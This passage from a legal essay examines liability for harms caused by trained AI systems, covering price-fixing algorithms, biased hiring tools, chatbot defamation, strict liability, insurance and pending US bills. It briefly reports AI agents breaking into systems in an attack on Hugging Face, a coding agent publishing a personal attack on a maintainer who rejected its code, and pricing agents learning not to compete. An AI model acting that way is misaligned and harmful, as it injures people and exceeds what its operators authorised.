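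Antitrust claims have a better chance when competitors share software or data, though sharing software may not be enough. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not require any hotel to follow the software's recommendations. The US government's case against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, concerned landlords' confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Regulators can enforce a limit on training data without proving what anyone intended the model to learn.

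New York and California have also changed their laws. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines several landlords' data. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. It also reduces what a plaintiff must allege to start a case. Neither statute clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learned from public prices not to compete. A federal bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024, which never became law, would not clearly have covered them either. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), it targeted algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data.

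### Old decisions used as labels

Discrimination law can impose liability without proof of intention. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its managers' past decisions. The managers interviewed 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 150 of 1,000 equally able female applicants. Each application is a training example, labelled by whether the managers interviewed the applicant. A tool that favours men will match these labels better than a fair one, so error feedback pushes it towards the managers' bias. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data may not help, because other details, such as a women's college or a career break, can indicate it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

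Labels can cause discrimination even if the people who chose them weren't prejudiced. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

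The company with the hiring tool could truthfully say that it never meant to discriminate. But since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), American workers have also been able to sue over disparate impact, which requires no intention. The applicant must first show that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If the tool selects 30% of men and 15% of women, it selects women at half the rate of men, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a rate below four-fifths of men's as evidence of disparate impact.

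English law also prohibits indirect discrimination without requiring intention. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older candidates were more likely to fail a civil service test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. This is particularly helpful to claimants when a neural network makes the selection.

The best-known American case about such tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim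 to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate impact a low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statutes, began closing its pending disparate-impact cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they must pay for statistical work that the commission might otherwise have done. States can also act, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring.

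### Invented accusations

In American defamation law, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Private individuals must generally prove at least negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

*Walters v. OpenAI* tested both standards. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money, although the suit had nothing to do with him.

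A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could be wrong, and he soon found that the accusation was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is not in itself careless. Walters was also a public figure and could not prove actual malice, because nobody at OpenAI knew about this particular mistake, even though the company knew that ChatGPT made them.

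On that reasoning, a public figure will rarely win a lawsuit over a chatbot's first false statement, because the developer can't know that a statement is false before the model produces it. But if the developer learns from a complaint that its chatbot is accusing an innocent person of fraud and does nothing, it can't plead ignorance when the chatbot repeats the accusation, just as a trader in Boonen's position couldn't ignore what he learned after writing his program. The developer may still be unable to remove one false claim from the model's weights, but it can often block answers about that person.

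English law is much harsher on publishers because claimants generally don't have to prove that the publisher was at fault for getting the facts wrong. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic story about the misbehaviour of an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued and won £1,750, although the newspaper said it had never meant him. A developer is in a similar position if its chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime. But since 2013 claimants have had to prove serious harm to their reputation, which would be difficult for someone like Walters if the only reader didn't believe the accusation. German courts can also act without proof of intention. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

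### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that, because AI programs have no intentions, courts should presume where necessary that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule for humans requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use an AI would instead have to act reasonably. Using AI would not lower the standard where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a financial adviser who must put the client first.

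Ayres and Balkin argue that the law protects honest mistakes mainly to preserve human freedom. A reporter who had to pay for every careless error about a senator might stop writing about senators. A chatbot has no freedom to lose and doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit. They would therefore treat a chatbot that generates false accusations as a badly designed product, and its developer would have to take reasonable care over training material, filters, testing and updates. Users would keep their ordinary protection, but a user who wrote a prompt to defame a public figure and then published the result would have acted with actual malice.

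Under this proposal, Walters would not have had to prove actual malice. He would still have lost, because the Georgia court found no negligence either.

The argument about freedom has a weakness, because the people who run a chatbot company can be frightened of lawsuits even though the chatbot can't. If every politician could sue for negligence, a developer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians' real crimes, and readers would lose true information. Ayres and Balkin reply that American law generally gives speech the same protection whether one considers the speaker's rights or the listener's. That is a fair point about doctrine, but it doesn't make the refusals any less likely. The proposal would also treat a newspaper differently depending on whether a reporter or a chatbot had written the same false sentence.

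The proposal is harder to apply to price-fixing, because a shop can't work out what to charge from a standard of "reasonable care", and firms may lawfully seek high profits. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order firms to ignore how their rivals would respond, since no sensible firm sets prices that way. A court could more easily require precautions, such as testing a pricing agent against copies of itself before using it. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* suggests penalising collusive prices in the training reward, but warns that such policies must be adapted to each market.

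Others doubt the premise that AI has no intentions, which Ayres and Balkin themselves limit to current systems and human-like intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed new strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat AI conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses an AI's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. A court would use this evidence to trace blame to the people involved.

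An expert could gather such evidence about the imaginary trading agent by running it in simulated markets with and without breakdowns. If the agent placed absurd offers only when it had signs that a breakdown was coming, the court could conclude that the strategy worked by exploiting mistakes, whatever its developer intended. The court would still have to decide whether to attribute that purpose to B2C2.

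In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) expect that treating increasingly autonomous systems as objects will lead to contradictory rulings, and they consider recognising some advanced systems as persons. They accept that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases without recognising AI persons. Personhood would not obviously help with price-fixing, because two AI persons that never communicated would still not have made an agreement.

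### Recklessness and crime

Criminal courts are less willing to replace a guilty mind with an objective standard, but several offences don't require a developer to have intended the harm. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Suppose a developer's tests show its medical chatbot recommending fatal doses, and its managers release it anyway. If a user dies, many American states could charge them with manslaughter, and some could charge them with reckless endangerment even if everyone survives. In England, gross negligence manslaughter doesn't require the managers to have noticed the risk, if there was an obvious and serious risk of death and their conduct was bad enough to be criminal. A company can commit corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty. Selling a misbranded medical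 device is a federal crime in the United States even without intention, and under *United States v. Park* (1975) executives can be guilty if they had the power to prevent the violation.

Hacking offences fit learned behaviour less well. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and want developers to design agents that obey the law. But the main American computer-crime statute requires intentional access to a computer, even where it punishes reckless damage, and the English offence of reckless damage requires the defendant to know that the act was unauthorised. Proof that someone had recklessly restarted OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack would not by itself show that the person intended the agents to break in.

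Prosecutors may also find it easier to charge the person closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The local prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

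## Which liability rule suits learned behaviour best?

Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Uber case, but a conviction doesn't compensate injured people. Legislators and judges still have to decide who pays when a trained system harms someone, including when everyone was careful. They can keep negligence or replace it with a stricter rule, and they can add insurance, a compensation fund or extra damages.

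Four criteria help to compare these options: whether the injured person is compensated, whether the developer has a reason to take care, whether it has a reason to avoid uses that do more harm than good, and what a claimant must prove about training. That proof can require retraining fifty networks.

### When a careful deployment still does harm

Suppose a deployment earns its maker $40 and causes $60 of expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the maker goes ahead, because it owes nothing if it takes those precautions and keeps the $40. The victims lose $60, so everyone together is $20 worse off. Under strict liability, the maker would earn $40 and pay out $60, so it doesn't go ahead.

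The economist Steven Shavell explained this difference in 1980. In a negligence case, the court asks how carefully the defendant acted, but seldom whether the defendant should have done less of the activity. Under strict liability, the firm has to consider that itself, because it pays for the harm it causes even when it was careful.

Suppose the public also gains $50 that the maker can't charge for. For example, a free skin classifier might save health insurers money by finding cancers early, although the insurers pay its developer nothing.

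| Uncharged public gain | Rule | Maker's decision | Maker | Victims | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Negligence | Goes ahead | +$40 | −$60 | $0 | −$20 |
| $0 | Strict liability | Stays out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | Negligence | Goes ahead | +$40 | −$60 | +$50 | +$30 |
| $50 | Strict liability | Stays out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Strict liability now stops a use worth $30. It stops a worthwhile use only if the gain the developer doesn't charge for is more than $20. If that gain were $10, the deployment would still do more harm than good. A developer that opposes strict liability because its product benefits society should therefore be able to say how large the benefit is and why customers don't already pay for it.

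A government could also keep strict liability and pay part of the compensation itself. If it covered $25 of the $60, the maker would pay $35 and earn $5, the victims would be fully compensated, and the public would still be $25 ahead.

Strict liability has another advantage for trained systems, because it encourages precautions that courts can't see. Suppose relabelling some photographs would cost a developer $5 and prevent $15 of harm, but no claimant would find out that the developer had considered it. Relabelling would save the developer $15 in damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

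If the developer always pays for harm, users have less reason to limit their use. Charging for each use helps because the price can include the expected harm, but many AI products have a flat monthly fee.

### Strict liability for developers

The law professor David Vladeck made the best-known case for strict liability in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), Vladeck thought existing rules worked well when harm could fairly be attributed to something a human did or failed to do. He proposed strict liability for injuries caused by fully autonomous machines when nobody could establish fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) describes this as essentially an insurance system run by the courts. Vladeck hoped it would cost less than arguing about fault, spread losses more fairly and make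 liability easier to predict.

The usual economic argument for making developers pay is that they can avoid the harm most cheaply. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, points out that developers know more about the system than consumers do and control its programming and updates. They can also spread the cost over their customers through the price.

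The strongest objection to strict liability is that it can discourage people from replacing something more dangerous. In the earlier example, doctors miss 200 of every 1,000 melanomas and a classifier misses 135. If 20 of the doctors' misses are careless and each late diagnosis costs $200,000, a hospital relying on doctors pays only for the careless misses, or $4 million. A strictly liable developer pays for all 135 of the classifier's misses, or $27 million, and has to recover that in its price. The hospital may therefore keep using doctors, even though they miss 65 more melanomas.

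A defect requirement, like the one in the European directive, reduces this problem because the developer doesn't pay for every miss. But it brings back some of the argument about what a better-trained system would have done.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi object instead that strict liability avoids the problem of unforeseeable harm without solving it, and punishes innovation too heavily. The first point is hard to accept as a criticism, since much of the rule's appeal is that it avoids an expensive dispute about foreseeability.

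Europe's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a narrower form of strict liability in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It would apply to operators of technology that can typically cause significant harm, mainly machines that move through public spaces. An operator is whoever benefits from the technology's use and controls its risk. If a hospital runs a delivery robot that the supplier constantly updates, both the hospital and the supplier might qualify as operators, and the one with more control would pay.

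The skin classifier would probably fall outside this proposal because it doesn't move, and the Group doubted that strict operator liability suited even surgical robots. The classifier's developer would still be liable for defects. If it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, as it is with most systems that keep learning, the Group wanted to remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

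The Group would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose there is a 30% chance that wrong labels caused the missed melanoma, a 25% chance that the rulers did, a 20% chance that an unlucky random start did, and a 25% chance that the cause was a blurred photograph of the patient. No single explanation is more likely than not, but the developer is responsible for the first three, which total 75%. A court following the Group's approach could make the developer prove that none of those three was to blame.

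Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticise the Group's report for covering too diverse a range of technologies. The criticism is reasonable, because a single set of principles is meant to apply to delivery robots, household appliances and medical software.

### Treating the system like an employee or an animal

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also recommended that anyone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable as if a human had done the work. In its example, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the hospital is liable even though it took every possible precaution.

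This rule would help the melanoma patient because she could ignore the training and compare the classifier's answer with what a competent dermatologist would have said about the same photograph. If a competent dermatologist would have recognised the irregular border, the hospital would be liable.

It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake once the machine is better than people. The Group discussed this at length but reached no final conclusion. It leaned towards comparing machines with humans until machines do better, and then with other available technology. If a robot makes a longer cut than the best robots would but a shorter one than a surgeon would, a court would have to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, which is close to an ordinary negligence question.

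The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed comparing an AI with an average instead. According to Dickinson, an AI would be reasonable under this test if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines doing the same task. Suppose doctors make 90% of the diagnoses and miss 200 melanomas in 1,000, while the classifier makes the rest and misses 135 in 1,000. The average is 193.5, so the classifier passes. If machines later make 90% of the diagnoses and miss an average of 100, the average for everyone falls to 110 and the same classifier fails.

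The standard therefore rises as technology improves, and nobody has to look inside the network. But until the classifier falls below that standard, patients whose cancers it misses cannot recover damages on this basis, even if it missed them because there was no ruler in the image.

American courts would also have to stretch existing doctrine to treat software as an employee. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note that the law of agency concerns relationships between persons.

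The engineers and lawyers Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu suggested in 2009 that the law could treat robots like domestic animals. In traditional American law, a tiger's owner is strictly liable for the harm it does, but a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous.

AI agents resemble animals in one respect, since people train both without fully controlling them. But a dog's owner can watch the dog grow up, while a hospital using an AI agent can't inspect the network's weights and may know much less about it than the developer does. A liability rule based on animal ownership could therefore make the hospital pay when the developer should.

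It would also need a different approach to knowledge. Every copy of a classifier has the same weights, so a failure in Leeds is a warning about the copy in Boston, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. If a court treated developers who knew of a failure in one copy as knowing of the flaw in every copy, they would have a good reason to fix known flaws but less reason to look for new ones.

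### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Ordinary damages can't deter a firm from risking a disaster too large for the firm to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He would allow this even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly, and would combine it with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

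Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion. If the developer can expect ten lawsuits over smaller failures of the same kind, courts could add $1 million to the damages in each. The developer would then pay the full expected loss while it still had the money.

The Hugging Face attack makes the idea of extra damages attractive, because the damage disclosed at first was small compared with what agents with the same abilities might do to a hospital or power company. But the amount depends on the one-in-a-million estimate. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the extra damages should be ten times higher, at $10 million per case, and experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree by much more than a factor of ten.

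The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If each victim in the example lost $50,000, an extra $1 million would be 20 times the compensation. Legislators could achieve a similar result with a fine or a tax, which can apply before anyone is hurt.

Weil's proposal might also discourage disclosure. Much of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI itself, and a company might disclose less if it expected to pay for a disaster that hadn't happened.

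### Insurance and compensation funds

A victim who wins damages from a bankrupt developer can collect little. The legal scholar Anat Lior is a leading advocate of using insurance to manage AI risk. An insurer can pay the victim and charge higher premiums to firms that take less care. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents that ask before taking important steps and keep proper logs, and warns that insurance without such conditions could make firms careless.

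The strongest objection to compulsory insurance is that it could effectively ban a new technology. Insurers price a risk from past claims, and a new technology has few, so nobody may be willing to sell the required cover. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies raised this objection but still supported compulsory insurance for some high-risk technologies.

Learned behaviour is especially hard to insure because one flaw can affect every customer at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the risks are independent, their insurer expects about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same classifier and one hidden flaw would affect them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but it has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million either way, but the shared flaw could bankrupt the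 insurer.

Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time.

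Insurers are also introducing new cover. Yao cites a policy that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched for small businesses in March 2026. Covering the largest developers will be harder. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

Compensation funds would pay victims even when nobody is liable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, to cover harm that was unforeseeable or would be too expensive to litigate. They took the idea from the schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails.

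For widespread but less serious harm, Mukherjee and Chang suggest copying the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear, and a claimant whose injury matches doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

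Such a table depends on knowing which injuries to expect. Officials could list a missed melanoma, but until researchers discovered that a model trained on insecure code could give dangerous medical advice, officials probably wouldn't have listed that.

The main objection to a fund is that it can weaken developers' incentive to take care. If two developers each pay a flat $1 million a year, and one injures 30 people while the other injures ten, neither saves money by preventing injuries. The fund could instead charge each developer $500,000 per injury, making their bills $15 million and $5 million. That would restore the incentive, but it would amount to strict liability with the fund collecting the money.

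Evidence from road accidents supports this concern. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that American no-fault laws, which reduced drivers' liability to one another, increased traffic deaths by about 10%. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted only a small role for compensation funds, mainly where the responsible technology was unidentified or uninsured. It also suggested compensating people seriously injured by hackers in the same way as victims of violent crime.

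### Does learning break the existing law?

Dickinson thinks legislators should mostly leave these questions to the courts. New technologies often frighten people into passing laws too early, and such laws can protect established companies and soon become outdated. When opaque AI causes harm, judges can already leave the loss with the injured person, infer carelessness from the kind of accident, adopt Diamantis's test or impose true strict liability. Dickinson says many of these options could work and doesn't choose between them.

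This flexibility makes the claim that existing law suffices less informative than it sounds. Under existing law, a court could refuse all compensation for faultless harm or make developers pay for all of it, so the claim leaves open whether the melanoma patient would be compensated.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that negligence law does not work for learning systems. Judges can usually allocate responsibility if the user controlled the output or the developer could foresee it. Mukherjee and Chang think modern agents can undermine both control and foreseeability at once, because the agents act unpredictably, change through interaction and take on tasks that nobody planned. Nobody can then tell what the people and the machines each contributed. Mukherjee and Chang would make developers and deployers strictly liable in high-risk fields, with less liability for firms that follow good practice.

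One incident is a fair test of this view. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Yao writes that the agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, and hadn't reviewed the post. Nobody seems to have asked for an attack, so this looks like the entanglement that Mukherjee and Chang describe.

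But a court doesn't have to separate the human and machine contributions to every sentence. Yao would start with the log, as in the Davos case, and ask whether the harmful step was a way of doing the authorised job or served a new aim. If it was part of the job, the agent resembles an independent contractor, and the operator's liability depends on how much control the operator kept. If it served a new aim, the agent resembles an employee who has abandoned the employer's business, and the developer should be liable for a defective design. In either case, the court can ask why the agent could publish accusations without approval.

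The law can excuse someone who hires a contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor. The comparison is weaker for AI agents because nobody can sue them. Yao addresses this by placing liability on the developer or deployer, which is sensible but goes beyond the contractor rule.

Like Matthias's argument, the theory of entanglement fits systems that keep adapting to their users better than it fits the skin classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a hiring agent that becomes discriminatory in use, but acknowledge that American discrimination law can already hold the employer liable. A companion chatbot that gradually becomes dangerous would be a stronger example.

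In their later paper on operational agency, Mukherjee and Chang are more conservative and keep fault as the basis for liability. If a system flagged a danger in its own logs, they would treat the developer as knowing about it. They would put most of the blame on a user who breaks through sound safeguards, but not when the developer's safeguards are known to fail on ordinary requests. They accept that nobody is at fault for behaviour that was truly unforeseeable.

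Existing law can therefore handle more cases than its critics claim, as long as somebody was careless and there are records. The main disagreement is about harm that careful people cause. Dickinson would leave potential victims to insure themselves. Insurance would compensate many of them, but in the example at the start, the maker would still deploy the system and society would still lose $20. The safe harbour for good practice can have the same effect. If it halved a careful maker's liability from $60 to $30, the maker would earn $10 from a deployment that does more harm than good.

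### How firms respond to liability

There is little direct evidence on how liability changes what AI developers do, but studies of other industries suggest that it has substantial effects, some of them unwelcome.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs encouraged American manufacturers to innovate. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but very high costs reduced it. In a 2022 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a clear example of high liability discouraging innovation. Patients with failed jaw implants had sued DuPont, which supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and implant patents fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Firms that sell cheap labels or give away models could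 react the same way if they faced claims far larger than their revenue.

Liability rules can also make one party more careful and another less so. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that this made accidents about 14% less likely, apparently because owners and pilots became more careful. Making AI developers pay for all harm could make hospitals and users less careful.

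But reducing liability doesn't always improve safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety in hospitals generally got worse after five American states capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005.

Chatbot companies have changed their products since the first lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine sued. Character.AI tried to make its product safer but also restricted who could use it, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. Politicians and journalists were also putting pressure on both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the changes.

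### The rules compared

| Rule | Does the injured person get paid? | Reason to take care? | Reason to limit use? | What must be proved about training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Only if someone was careless | Yes, for care a court can check | Weak | Often a careless choice and its effect |
| Strict liability for developers | Yes, if the developer can pay | Strong | Strong, sometimes too strong | Nothing, unless the rule requires a defect |
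| Employer's liability | Yes, if the system did worse than the standard | Strong for the deployer | Moderate | Nothing |
| Animal owner's liability | Yes, once the danger is known | Strong after a warning | Strong after a warning | What the owner knew |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes, with extra | Strong | Strong | That the failure could have been a disaster |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if someone is liable | Depends on the premium | Depends on the premium | Whatever the liability rule requires |
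| Compensation fund | Yes, within its rules | Weak with a flat levy | Weak with a flat levy | Little or nothing |

For a system that does one job and can injure people, strict liability for the developer seems the best choice if the claimant can prove a defect from results alone. The melanoma patient could show that the app missed far more cancers in photos without a ruler than in photos with one, and wouldn't have to establish which training decision was careless. The developer wouldn't have to pay for cancers that even an excellent classifier would miss. A hospital that uses the tool instead of a dermatologist should also be liable for the tool's mistakes as it would be for the dermatologist's, so that it can't save money by replacing staff with a worse machine.

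The case is weaker for general chatbots. Their makers probably can't charge for all the benefits the chatbots provide, and it is often hard to tell what harm a chatbot caused. Negligence may be adequate for most financial losses, with a stricter rule for death and serious injury. Insurance would support either rule but can't replace it. A fund makes most sense for victims who can't find a solvent defendant.

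### Pending American reforms

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, led by law professor Mark Geistfeld. It chose to write principles because courts had decided too few AI cases for a Restatement to summarise. Principles can recommend new rules to judges and legislators, but they aren't law. No final text is known to have appeared by early December 2026.

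The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Injured people could sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability and let states give people more protection.

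The bill would settle whether a skin app or chatbot is a product, but not whether it is defective. As of early December 2026, there is no known vote by the full Senate. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

A Rhode Island bill of 2025 would have gone further, making developers of advanced models strictly liable to people other than their users when a model did something that would be a wrong if a human did it. It did not pass that year. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, as long as the developers publish certain information about those systems. Under the act, if a dermatologist had used the skin classifier, the patient might have a claim only against the dermatologist or the hospital, neither of which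 had any say in how the developer trained it.
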